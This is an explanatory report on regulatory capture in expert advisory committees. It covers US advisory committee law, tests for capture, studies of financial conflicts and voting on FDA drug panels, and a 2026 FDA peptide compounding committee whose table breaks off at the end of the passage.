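# Capture and Influence in Advisory Bodies to Technology Regulators

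## What advisory bodies do and what would count as capture

An advisory body is a standing group of outsiders that gives a regulator non-binding advice. Its members may be scientists, company employees, consumer advocates, trade unionists or local officials, and they usually keep their jobs while they serve. Regulators of medicines, banks, telephone networks and personal data have long worked with such bodies, and the authorities that apply the newer laws on artificial intelligence, such as the European Commission's AI Office, have begun to do the same. In the United States, federal agencies reported 1,021 advisory committees in fiscal year 2023, including 264 in the health department and three in the housing department, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service overview (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024).

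The people who know most about a regulated business often earn their living from it. A bank's risk manager may understand better than any official how a new capital rule will work, but the bank will also have to pay to comply with it. This is why people have long suspected that advisory bodies give industry a way to write its own rules.

### Why regulators ask outsiders

An agency cannot employ a specialist in every rare disease or network technology it may have to rule on, so it borrows specialists for a few days a year. Independent public review also gives the agency legitimacy by making its decisions easier to defend. That benefit depends partly on appearances. Nazzaro (2008) told Congress in *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, testimony for its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that committees must be independent and balanced, and must also be perceived that way.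 Finally, a committee helps officials learn who will fight a proposal, and why, before they commit to it.

These purposes conflict when an agency chooses members. For disinterested expertise, it should look for people with no stake in the outcome, but to hear objections it needs people with a large stake.

### From appointment to decision

Congress set the basic U.S. rules for federal advisory committees in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Committees had multiplied without common procedures, and legislators feared that special interests had too much sway over agency officials. The text now in force, *Federal Advisory Committees* (U.S. Congress, 2022), bars a committee from meeting until it has a charter stating its objectives, duties, estimated cost and expected number of meetings. The charter generally lapses after two years unless the agency renews it.

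The agency head then usually picks the members. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. If the agency chose to set up the committee, officials must also file a plan for finding candidates and judging the balance. A civil servant, the designated federal officer, calls or approves each meeting, approves the agenda, attends, and may adjourn it. The agency announces the date at least fifteen days ahead. Members read papers and deliberate in open session, and anyone may file a written statement. The public may inspect the minutes, drafts, studies and working papers. The committee then makes its recommendation, and a federal official alone decides what to do.

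The rules on openness have large gaps. Agencies may close a meeting to protect trade secrets. The Act does not apply to subcommittees that report to a parent committee, and members may meet in private for preparatory work, which includes gathering information, analysing the issues and drafting position papers. Congress also exempted committees that advise the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The General Services Administration, which oversees the committee system, cannot veto another agency's choices about balance, and Nazzaro noted that courts have left agencies broad discretion over it.

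Congress said that anyone who creates an advisory committee should ensure that its advice is free of inappropriate influence "by the appointing authority or by any special interest". Discussions of capture usually focus on special interests, but the appointing authority, which chooses the members and approves the agenda, has at least as many ways to distort the advice.

### Two kinds of member

A representative member openly speaks for an organisation or interest, such as a trade association, a union or a consumer group. A personal-capacity member sits as an individual expert and should act independently. Under American law, personal-capacity members are special government employees and may serve for up to 130 days in any 365-day period. The European Commission makes a similar distinction but has more categories.

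The two kinds of member face very different rules on conflicts of interest, meaning financial or other ties that could bias a member's advice. Agencies appoint representatives to bring a known bias, so they do not screen them for such ties. Special government employees must file a confidential form each year listing the income sources and assets, but not the amounts, of themselves, their spouses and their dependent children. If the form reveals a conflict, the appointing official may still grant a waiver after deciding that the need for the member's services outweighs it. A standing exemption also lets these members advise on matters that affect their employer only as one of a class of firms, but it does not cover shares they own in the employer.

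Wrongly labeling a member as a representative therefore removes the check. GAO found in 2004 that the Departments of Energy, the Interior and Agriculture had appointed most or all of their members as representatives, including people they had asked to advise on the government's behalf. Nazzaro warned four years later that some agencies might still be mislabeling members this way.

A committee can include both individual experts and representatives. When the US telecoms regulator, the FCC (2017), sought members for a committee on broadband deployment, it barred registered lobbyists from the expert seats but not from the representative seats. This mix makes it harder to count members by allegiance, because a representative's allegiance is public, but a professor with consulting income from the same industry may be listed only as a professor.

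### What capture means and how to test for it

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated or otherwise interested group lastingly shifts a regulator's decisions away from the public interest and towards the group's own. Carpenter and Moss, who think observers diagnose capture far too casually, give a similar definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). The group must itself help cause the shift. If a minister fills a committee with allies to get a convenient answer, the advice is compromised, but this does not show that anyone has captured the regulator.

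Carpenter and Moss set three tests for an allegation of capture. The person making it should first give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the interest of the group accused of capture. Finally, they should show that the group acted to bring about this shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

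The public interest is hard to define. Engstrom (2013) observed in *Corralling Capture* that advocates can frame virtually any policy as serving it. In an interview with the online magazine ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the purposes that legislators have written into statute as a practical standard. This gives analysts a firm basis for comparison, but it fails where an industry shaped the statute.

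An industry's wish to capture its regulator is weak evidence that it succeeded. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator. Olney wrote that the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads" and would come to share their views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of early capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome, not direct evidence of what the commission later did.

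Capture also varies in degree. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter express the difference between strong and weak capture as an inequality. Let B be a regulation's benefits, K its costs, C the loss due to capture and η the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is strong if a regulation that would otherwise be worth having falls below that threshold, so that B − K − C < η. It is weak if the regulation is still worth having. With benefits of 100, costs of 60 and a threshold of zero, capture is weak as long as the loss is no more than 40. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare, so they prefer repairing institutions to abolishing them.

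Capture can tighten or loosen regulation. Earlier economists worried mainly about established firms using regulation to keep out rivals. Carpenter and Moss think firms now more often seek looser rules and weaker enforcement, which they call corrosive capture.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Critics of advisory bodies tend to go from counting seats to concluding that the public is harmed. That argument involves at least four claims.

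| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One interest has an unequal seat share | A membership list and a clear rule for sorting members | How those members behave |
| An interest influenced the advice | Votes, minutes, successive drafts, comparisons between members | Whether the regulator took any notice |
| The advice influenced the decision | A credible estimate of what the regulator would otherwise have decided | Whether the change was for the worse |
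| The decision harmed the public interest | A stated yardstick and a comparison with the outcome of the alternative decision | Whether the shift was lasting and intended |

Seat share is the fraction of a committee's members who belong to a given category of interest. On a committee of sixteen, the median size of US federal advisory committees in 2020, twelve company employees would give companies a seat share of 75 per cent. This gives them an opportunity to influence the committee, but the twelve may not act together, since an established network operator and a firm trying to enter its market may want opposite things.

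To establish influence on the advice, a researcher has to compare members of the same committee. Members without a stake provide only a rough comparison. They heard the same question and read the same papers, but members with industry ties may also differ from them in specialty and experience. Studies of drug committees often report the difference in voting between the two groups as an odds ratio.

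A single regulator makes each decision once, so there is no second decision, made without the committee's advice, to compare it with. If the regulator does what the committee recommended, it may have followed the advice, reached the same view from the same evidence, or picked the members because it knew what they would say. Separating these explanations requires a reasoned estimate of what the regulator would have done without the advice or with a different committee. A draft rule from before the committee met can help, as can similar decisions that never went to a committee. However, officials may refer only the hard cases, which would make the two groups of decisions different from the start.

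Showing that influence harmed the public requires a separate comparison with what would have happened without it. Suppose company engineers persuade the committee, and through it the regulator, to drop a requirement from a safety rule. The public may be better off if no manufacturer could have met the requirement, but it is worse off if manufacturers could have met the requirement at modest cost and prevented injuries by doing so. The record of who persuaded whom would be the same in either case.

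Yackee (2013), in *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking*, makes a related distinction between influence and control, and treats influence as necessary but not sufficient for capture. Access is even weaker evidence of capture than influence. The policy paper *Captured by financial institutions?* uses data on lobby meetings to show that financial firms have substantial access to European Commission policymakers, but it treats capture as a possibility that depends on the policymakers' incentives and surroundings.

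### How industry can prevail without capture

Industry members may dominate a discussion because they know the most. Moss and Carpenter summarise a theoretical model of this situation by the political scientist Nolan McCarty. When a policy area is complex, a regulator that sincerely pursues the public interest may have to depend on companies for specialised information, and its decisions will then seem to favour them. The result may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. On this argument, neither a committee full of industry experts nor a run of industry-friendly decisions is enough to infer capture.

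Agreement with industry can also be a coincidence of interests. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, which then regulated American broadcasting, refused to widen the band of frequencies open to radio stations. Every major interest group, from listeners to equipment manufacturers, supported the decision, which kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. Later writers attributed the refusal to established broadcasters who wanted to keep competitors out, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence for this in the historical record.

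Engstrom goes further and finds little solid evidence for the classic form of capture, in which concentrated interests systematically beat diffuse ones. Diffuse interests often do well, and concentrated ones sometimes lose badly. But Engstrom also concedes that scholars may have been looking in the wrong place, since the greater danger may lie in individual rulings and enforcement decisions, which are harder for outsiders to follow than rulemaking. Carpenter and Moss likewise accept that their demand for proof of intent may cause them to miss real cases. The objection is strong against anyone who infers capture only from who holds seats or from outcomes, but much weaker where drafts, votes and correspondence show how a particular interest changed a particular text. And even innocent dependence on industry's knowledge gives companies an opening to decide what the regulator learns.

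### Five channels of influence

The first step is selecting members, and an appointing authority can stack a committee by choosing members who will give the answer it wants. A recent American dispute shows how much control an appointing authority can exert over membership. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccine policy to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and named the first replacements two days later. In March 2026 a federal judge found that the new committee probably breached the Act's balance requirement. According to Say Ahhh! Health Policy Blog's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee and Changes* (2026), the judge found that only six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience of vaccines, and suspended the appointments and the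 committee's votes.

That ruling was preliminary, and the government appealed the part that blocked the appointments. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that at a hearing in October 2026, some appeals judges doubted whether the lower court had justified the block. The committee had not met since March. The pressure in this case came from the appointing authority, so a theory of capture limited to industry influence would not have covered it.

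Agenda control is the power to decide whether a body meets, what it is asked, how the question is worded and what it sees first. American law gives much of this power to the designated federal officer, whose approval an agency's committee needs to meet or adopt an agenda. Even a well-balanced committee can do little about a question it is never asked, and it can't easily fix one that leaves out the most important option.

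Groups with equal seats on a committee can still have unequal time and money for its work. The Act allows agencies to pay members but does not require it. The FCC asked members of its broadband committee to commit to two years and at least three full-day meetings a year, and warned that subcommittee work might take substantial additional time. A large company can assign that work to salaried staff supported by lawyers and engineers, while a small consumer group may have to take its only specialist off all other work.

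Control of information is harder to see from outside. Companies often hold the test results, cost figures and network data that a recommendation depends on, and they can choose what to volunteer. Agency staff have a similar power when they write the briefing papers. Whoever writes the first draft also decides what everyone else must argue against, and under the American rules a subcommittee can write that draft in private.

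The last issue is the regulator's freedom to ignore advice. A legal duty to respond publicly to advisers' recommendations would at least expose a refusal. The Act imposes a similar duty only for committees that advise the President, who must report to Congress within a year with either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. Agencies have no such duty to their own committees. Other statutes can limit agencies' freedom to ignore advice, as the vaccine dispute shows. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the childhood vaccination schedule without consulting the immunization committee. The judge suspended that change too, because the director could not simply bypass a committee whose recommendations Congress had tied to insurance coverage and several public health programmes.

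## Financial ties and votes on FDA drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its drug committees are useful for studying how money influences advice because they vote in public on yes-or-no questions, an official reads out members' financial ties at the start, and the agency publishes the transcripts. Researchers can therefore compare the votes of members with and without industry money who heard the same evidence about the same drug. They have found that removing the members with ties would rarely have changed a committee's verdict, but they disagree about whether a tie to a company makes a member more likely to favor its drug.

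### How a committee meets and votes

The FDA takes only some drugs to a committee. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) reports that committees met before 21 per cent of the approvals of new chemical entities (broadly, drugs with a new active ingredient) in 2001. Agency staff choose the topic and decide what expertise the panel needs. Standing members serve terms of up to four years, and the FDA adds temporary members for a single meeting when it lacks a quorum or a specialty. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) reports that meetings about a specific product had an average of 12.4 members, of whom 5.2, or about two-fifths, were temporary.

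Most members are academic scientists and physicians. Drug committees must also include a consumer representative, and since 1991 the FDA has appointed patient representatives. Despite being called representatives, both serve as special government employees, so the financial rules apply to them. Only the industry representative actually serves as a representative member, and that person joins the discussion but has no vote.

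An official opens the meeting by reading the conflict statement. The sponsor, the company seeking approval, presents its case with a team of employees and paid consultants. FDA staff also take part, and the agency may invite guest speakers to present research. Patients, doctors, campaigners and anyone else with relevant information may then speak at the open public hearing. The members discuss what they have heard and vote on questions such as whether the FDA should approve the drug. Until 2007 they voted one after another, so the last to vote knew how everyone else had voted. The agency then switched to simultaneous voting. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines how that change affected discussion. The FDA makes the final decision and may go against the vote.

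### Disclosure, recusal and waivers

FDA committee members report their finances before each meeting, listing investments, jobs, consulting work, grants, patents and speaking fees connected with the topic. Federal law bars them from matters that could affect those interests. If the FDA finds a conflict, it can exclude the member (recusal) or grant a waiver. It usually grants a waiver because it needs the member, but it may also do so because the interest is too small to threaten the integrity of the member's work. The agency must publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least fifteen days before the meeting.

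GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes a typical waiver. In January 2025 the FDA let a member who held between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms take part in a meeting on an injection for leg pain. The agency judged the member's expertise necessary and noted that the shares made up less than 5 per cent of the member's investments outside real estate.

Some ties fall short of a legal conflict but would lead a reasonable person to doubt a committee member's impartiality. The FDA calls these appearance issues and can authorise the member to take part anyway. It granted 123 such authorisations between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. It does not publish them, and officials told GAO this is because federal ethics regulations generally forbid it. The agency relies on what members report and does not check other sources. In 2019 it withdrew its public guidance on how it judges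 financial conflicts. It had not issued a replacement by March 2026, although Congress had required guidance more than thirteen years earlier.

The FDA's rules on members' financial ties have alternated between lax and strict. In the early 2000s the agency automatically excluded members only if their investments in an affected company exceeded $100,000 or 15 per cent of their net worth. Lurie and colleagues found that at least one voting participant disclosed a financial tie at 73 per cent of the 221 drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004, while the agency recused about 1 per cent of committee members. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007, and the next year the FDA lowered its limit on a member's combined disqualifying interests to $50,000.

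Congress lifted the cap on waivers in 2012, but they stayed rare. GAO's figures cover 107 meetings of drug committees, excluding the two that review opioids, between June 2018 and the end of fiscal year 2024. For those meetings, the FDA invited members 2,566 times and granted 51 waivers, 24 of them for the cancer drugs committee. The main studies of voting rely mostly on meetings from the earlier, laxer period, so they describe committees that had more members with conflicts of interest than today's committees do.

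### Do members with ties vote differently?

Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. His team used the 2001–2004 transcripts to pick 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a specific drug, and took one question from each. When they excluded the votes of everyone with a tie to the sponsor or a competitor, the majority's verdict did not change at any meeting.

Recounting the votes without members who had financial ties made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 of the 43 meetings where someone had a tie, and more favourable at only 8. Much of this apparent tilt towards industry may be arithmetic. If a panel backs a drug by twelve votes to none and three members have ties, removing them shrinks the margin from twelve to nine, even though they voted the same way as their colleagues.

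Ackerley and colleagues worked for Eastern Research Group, a consulting firm the FDA had hired to extend Lurie's analysis. Public Citizen gave them the original data, and they added later meetings and committees on medical devices and biological products such as vaccines, for a total of 172 votes. When they removed members with ties to the sponsor, the margin became less favourable at 49 meetings and more favourable at 19. When they also excluded unanimous votes, the difference nearly disappeared, with the margin less favourable at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18.

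In the larger sample, removing everyone with a financial tie did change the result at 7 of 139 meetings. Four results became tied votes, and two tied votes broke, one for the product and one against. The only full reversal was of a May 2007 vote, in which a vaccine committee decided nine to six that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, would exceed its risks for young children without a history of wheezing. That result depended on members with financial ties to the manufacturer's competitors. Four of the seven changes went against the product and three in its favour.

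Both teams also compared individual members within each meeting. They calculated a relative risk by dividing the share of members with ties who voted for the drug by the share of members without ties who did, so a value of 1 means no difference. Members with ties to the sponsor were, if anything, less likely to vote for the drug, with a relative risk of 0.74 in Lurie's study and 0.85 in Ackerley's, but neither figure differed significantly from 1. For members with ties to a competitor, the figures were 1.20 and 1.13, and only Lurie's 1.20 was statistically significant. However, Ackerley's team also ran a separate simulation and found that this group cast significantly more favourable votes than chance would explain.

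When consultants to a competitor voted in favour of a drug, Lurie's team suggested that any industry tie might signal a generally friendly attitude to drug companies. The FDA objected that members with money from a rival should want the drug to fail, so these members had voted against their own interest. Both explanations fit the votes. The FDA's is the natural one if the concern is that members protect their own income, but it would miss a shared outlook that makes industry consultants favour every company's products, which could also distort their advice.

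*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions, at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favor than members without ties (odds ratio 1.49, p = 0.03). For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48).

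Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had an odds ratio of 4.97. This estimate needs caution because it probably rests on a small number of people. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) lists the six most common kinds of tie in the data, from consulting down to work on trial-monitoring boards, and company advisory boards are not among them. Still, a seat on one company's board plausibly creates a closer bond than a lecture fee.

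In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a consistent but weak positive association between financial ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's own narrow measure of conflicts. With a broader measure, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, predicted votes better than financial ties did.

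| Study | Votes examined | Type of tie | Association with votes for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 76 drug meetings, 2001–2004 | Sponsor | Relative risk 0.74, not significant |
| | | Competitor | Relative risk 1.20, significant |
| Ackerley and colleagues | 172 drug, biologic and device meetings, 2001–2008 | Sponsor | Relative risk 0.85, not significant |
| | | Competitor | Relative risk 1.13, not significant |
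| Pham-Kanter | 15,739 votes at 379 drug meetings, 1997–2011 | Sponsor only | Odds ratio 1.49, significant |
| | | Sponsor and competitor | Odds ratio 1.16, not significant |
| Cooper and Golec | Drug approval recommendations | FDA's narrow measure | Weakly positive |
| | | Broader measure | Negative, significant |

### What an odds ratio of 1.49 does to a panel

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p). An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. An odds ratio of 1.49 therefore means that the odds of a favourable vote are 49 per cent higher in the first group, which is not the same as the vote being 49 per cent more likely.

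Suppose members without ties vote for a drug 60 per cent of the time, so their odds of voting for it are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For members with ties only to the sponsor, the odds ratio of 1.49 raises this to 1.5 × 1.49 = 2.235. That is a probability of 2.235/3.235, or about 69 per cent, which is nine percentage points higher. If 90 per cent of members without ties support the drug, the same odds ratio adds only about three points.

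A financial tie is much less likely to change a panel's verdict than to change the member's own vote. On a panel of thirteen who each have a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, independently of one another, one member decides the outcome only if the other twelve split six to six, which happens about 18 per cent of the time. If a tie to the sponsor raises that member's chance of voting yes by 9 percentage points, it would change the verdict of about one panel in sixty (0.18 × 0.09 ≈ 0.016). With three such members, ties would change about one in twenty.

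Outcomes on real panels probably flip less often than this, because members hear the same evidence and tend to agree. Nearly half of the 139 votes that Ackerley's team recounted were unanimous. It would also be unusual for one panel to have three sponsor-only ties. In Pham-Kanter's data, the median share of people at a meeting who had any reported conflict was about 13 per cent, or one or two members out of thirteen.

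The relative risk of 1.1 that Lurie's team found refers to the individual vote of a person with a conflict. The team at one point applied it to the whole panel, writing that it meant a 10 per cent greater likelihood, for each person with a conflict, that the meeting would favour the drug. Members with ties could still shift a panel by persuading the rest. Both teams looked for this by testing whether panels with more conflicted members were more favourable overall, and neither found a statistically significant relationship.

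One important exception to these averages was a 2005 panel that considered the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers. Members who had received consulting fees from at least one of the manufacturers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, against 56 per cent for members without conflicts (an odds ratio of about ten). Without the votes of the members with conflicts, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

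The meeting fell just after the period Lurie's team studied, but their method would have excluded it anyway because the FDA did not class it as a meeting about a specific product. Ackerley's team also left out these general meetings, so the recounts omit the type of meeting where disclosed ties were more common. Lurie and colleagues found that voting participants disclosed ties in 34 per cent of appearances at general meetings, against 23 per cent at product meetings. The disclosures at general meetings also usually gave fewer details.

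### Why the studies disagree

Lack of data explains part of the disagreement. Lurie's estimate for sponsor ties came from only 11 meetings, too few to detect anything but a very large effect, while Ackerley's team had 39. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Pham-Kanter's rise from 60 to 69 per cent is a relative risk of 1.15, just above the range that Ackerley's data allowed (0.66 to 1.10). Pham-Kanter's estimate has its own margin of error, so the two results may still be compatible, but Ackerley's points towards harsher votes and Pham-Kanter's towards kinder ones.

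How the researchers classified members probably matters more. Ackerley's team counted anyone with a tie to the sponsor as having a sponsor conflict, including people who also worked for its rivals. If only exclusive ties create a bias, as Pham-Kanter found, combining the two groups makes the bias look smaller. Someone who advises five companies in a field may have less reason to please any one of them, and may also know the field better and be harder to impress.

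A similar mixture could explain Cooper and Golec's reversal. A broad definition of conflict includes more experts with some industry contact, and industry deals mainly with experienced people. If experienced people are more sceptical of new drugs, the broad measure will make their scepticism look like an effect of industry money. This is a conjecture, but it fits Cooper and Golec's finding that expertise predicts votes better than money does.

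Selection affects all the results, because the FDA removes the people with the most serious conflicts before the vote, so they never enter the data. A weak association between financial ties and votes among those who remain may mean that money has little effect, or that screening works. The data on ties also come from what members reported about themselves. Unreported ties would put some conflicted members in the comparison group and make the two groups look more alike.

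Several of the researchers had institutional backers with a stake in the findings. Public Citizen had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure in 2001, and the FDA paid for the Ackerley study. Golec and Cooper (2015) published *FDA Advisory Committees*, an earlier analysis of more than 5,700 votes, through a George Mason University institute whose board included a lawyer from the drug company Pfizer. *FDA Advisory Committees* argues that members with conflicts of interest judge drugs better, because their votes for approval more often match the FDA's eventual decision. This is weak evidence of better judgment because the FDA hears the committee before it decides, so agreement may show that the agency listened to those members rather than that they were right.

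There is probably a modest bias among members whose only financial ties are to the sponsor. Pham-Kanter's data set is the largest compared here, and it separates out these members, whose self-interest is clearest. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that industry money regularly determines what these committees recommend.

### Speakers at the public hearing

Financial ties are much more strongly linked to the opinions of public speakers, who have no vote, than to the votes of committee members. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review published in June 2026, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand gathered 18 studies covering committee activity from 1997 to 2022. The evidence on members' votes was mixed, and some studies found no significant association. Public speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more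 likely to testify in the drug's favour, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. If speakers without conflicts had a 60 per cent chance of testifying in favour, those ratios would put the chance for speakers with conflicts at between 82 and 90 per cent.

This does not mean that payment changed the speakers' minds, because a company will naturally invite patients whom its drug has helped and may pay their fares. Lurie's team counted 47 cases in which a sponsor flew in a public speaker. Leah Rand, who also co-wrote the review, led a more recent study. In it, 99 per cent of patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug supported approval, while 72 per cent of testimonies from public health advocates did not, according to Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings*. Sponsors can therefore tilt a hearing by bringing in people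 who already support the drug.

The same study found that speakers with conflicts were only 11 per cent more likely to support the drug. This looks far smaller than the review's odds ratios partly because it compares probabilities rather than odds. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reported that 82 per cent of all speakers backed approval. If 80 per cent of speakers without a conflict did so, an 11 per cent increase would put support among those with a conflict at about 89 per cent, which is an odds ratio of about two.

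The FDA encourages public speakers to disclose their ties but does not require it. At the 17 opioid meetings that GAO reviewed, speakers made a disclosure statement in 109 of 137 presentations. Most said they had no relevant interests, but several had accepted travel or lodging from the company whose drug was under review. It is unknown whether any of this testimony affects votes, and Mass General Brigham notes that Rand's team did not design their study to find out.

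Experts who speak for the sponsor are a separate group, and they usually have financial ties to industry. Brennan (2017), in *Researchers Find Most Expert Speakers at FDA ODAC Meetings Receive Sizable Industry*, reports that 92.1 per cent of such experts at cancer drug meetings had received industry payments, with a median of $35,435. Committee members know that these experts speak for the sponsor, but may not know who paid for a patient's flight to the meeting.

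### Patient and consumer representatives

Patient and consumer representatives do vote. Few have direct financial ties to drug companies, and their links are usually through advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, traced these links for 234 drug committee meetings between 2013 and 2022. They searched meeting records and the web for organisations in which each representative held a leading role or was repeatedly active, then searched annual reports and websites for drug company donations to those groups in the year of the meeting.

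At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative was active in a group that received drug company money. At 11 per cent, the group's donors included the sponsor of the drug under review. Representatives often did not disclose at the meeting that they belonged to a group the sponsor funded, and the FDA has no mechanism for telling the public who funds a representative's organisation.

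The true figures are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no drug company donors in any year for which they found no donor information. The breakdown by committee is less informative than it looks, because only 39 people filled the consumer seat at 224 meetings across all committees. At the nervous system drugs committee, 89 per cent of meetings had a consumer representative with such ties, but one long-serving member could account for most of that figure.

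These numbers measure ties and do not show whether those ties changed votes. Kanter and Mankowitz treat influence on the committees as a separate question, noting only that one or two representatives could tip a close vote. The working paper behind Cooper and Golec's study, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, offers a hint that advocacy links matter, since members' associations with advocacy groups helped to explain their votes. But those links pushed some members towards approval and others against it. A person with a serious illness may want a new drug approved regardless of who funds the patient group, and a simple comparison of votes could not separate that wish from the effect of a donation.

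The FDA may know of some of these ties. Its 2016 draft guidance treats active participation in a group with a financial relationship to the sponsor as an appearance issue, which members must report. Yet the disclosure form covers such links in a catch-all section, "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 per cent of the form. The section's instructions do not mention organisational relationships. In some cases the agency itself may be unaware of the relationship, according to Kanter, quoted in *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded* (Millman, 2026). A clearer question on the form would take little effort to add and would not remove anyone from a committee.

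### What strict rules cost

Excluding advisers with financial ties makes committees harder to fill. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have pointed out that the FDA and the industry want the same people, because companies that develop drugs hire academic specialists to help test them. McComas, Tuite and Sherman (2005) call this the "shared pool" dilemma in *Conflicted Scientists*. The 92 FDA advisers they surveyed acknowledged that qualified scientists without ties are hard to recruit. They also generally thought the committees were impartial, though advisers are not neutral judges of their own committees.

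In 2005, a committee assessed the cardiovascular risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, without a cardiologist present, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. After Congress tightened the rules on such conflicts in 2007, the head of the FDA's drug centre said it had become hard to fill vacancies with people experienced in drug science, according to Golec and Cooper. The problem is worst for rare diseases. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* gives the example of a specialist who is one of the world's few experts in a disease and has helped to run the trial of the drug under review. A strict rule would exclude that person and might leave nobody on the panel who had treated the disease.

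Cooper and Golec found that after the 2007 law, the average expertise of committee members dropped sharply and votes for approval increased. If the law caused both changes, it backfired, because Congress had feared that members with conflicts were too generous to drug companies, and their replacements were even more generous. But the FDA also moved to simultaneous voting in 2007, so anyone comparing votes before and after that year has to separate the effect of the new members from the effects of the new procedure and any change in the quality of the drugs.

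Finding experts without ties may also be easier than critics of the rules suggest. Even under the lax rules of 2001 to 2004, no more than 20 per cent of appearances involved a disclosed tie in 7 of the 16 committees that Lurie's team examined. Disinterested experts evidently exist in many fields. A recommendation is also easier to defend when nobody who voted for it was paid by the sponsor, a benefit that vote counts don't measure.

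Pham-Kanter's results suggest a narrower rule than a general ban. The FDA could bar members whose only industry tie is to the sponsor, especially those who sit on the sponsor's advisory boards, and grant waivers more readily to specialists who work with several competing firms. This would remove the group with the clearest sign of bias and keep many of the most experienced people. It would not help with a rare disease that only one company is trying to treat. In that case, the agency could still let the conflicted specialist speak but not vote, since the law allows waivers limited to discussion.

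## FDA control over who sits and what is asked

Studies of financial ties and votes compare members whom the FDA has already chosen and screened, so they can't show what happens when the officials choosing members want a particular answer. A meeting of the FDA's Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee on 23 and 24 July 2026 comes closer to showing this. Eight of its members were recent appointees, most of them with a business interest in the products under review, and the committee recommended what the health secretary had said he wanted.

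### The peptide meeting

Compounding pharmacies mix medicines for individual patients, and the FDA does not review these mixtures before patients take them. The committee advises on which ingredients belong on the 503A bulks list of extra substances these pharmacies may use. In July it considered seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that clinics and influencers promote for healing injuries, building muscle or slowing ageing. The FDA had effectively banned pharmacies from using them in 2023 because of possible safety risks.

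Earlier versions of the committee had voted against several other peptides. Their members came mostly from universities, including Duke, Harvard and Johns Hopkins, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026). The new group included more than half a dozen people who ran clinics, online businesses or pharmacies specialising in peptides. One charged $500 for a consultation on peptides and hormones, and promoted BPC-157, the best known of the seven peptides, on Instagram and TikTok. Another was a pharmacist in a family business that sells compounded drugs. His mother, a member of Congress, had written to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the year before to ask for looser rules.

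The agency's own scientists opposed all seven peptides. They found no human studies of TB-500 or KPV. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) reports that they found one trial of BPC-157 for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. It had 46 participants, who took the peptide as an enema rather than an injection, and its results appeared only in a conference abstract. The week before the meeting, some staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest on the panel, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for regulatory specialists.

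The committee nevertheless backed six of the seven peptides. The tallies below come from a trade group's summary, the American Med Spa Association's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Adding Six of Seven Peptides to Compounding List* (2026).

| Peptide | Yes | No | Abstained | Result if one voter had switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPC-157 | 8 | 6 | 1 | Tie, 7–7 |
| KPV | 8 | 6 | 1 | Tie, 7–7 |
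| TB-500 | 8 | 6 | 1 | Tie, 7–7 |
| MOTS-c | 7 | 5 | 2 | Tie, 6–6 |
| Epitalon | 7 | 4 | 1 | Still in favour, 6–5 |
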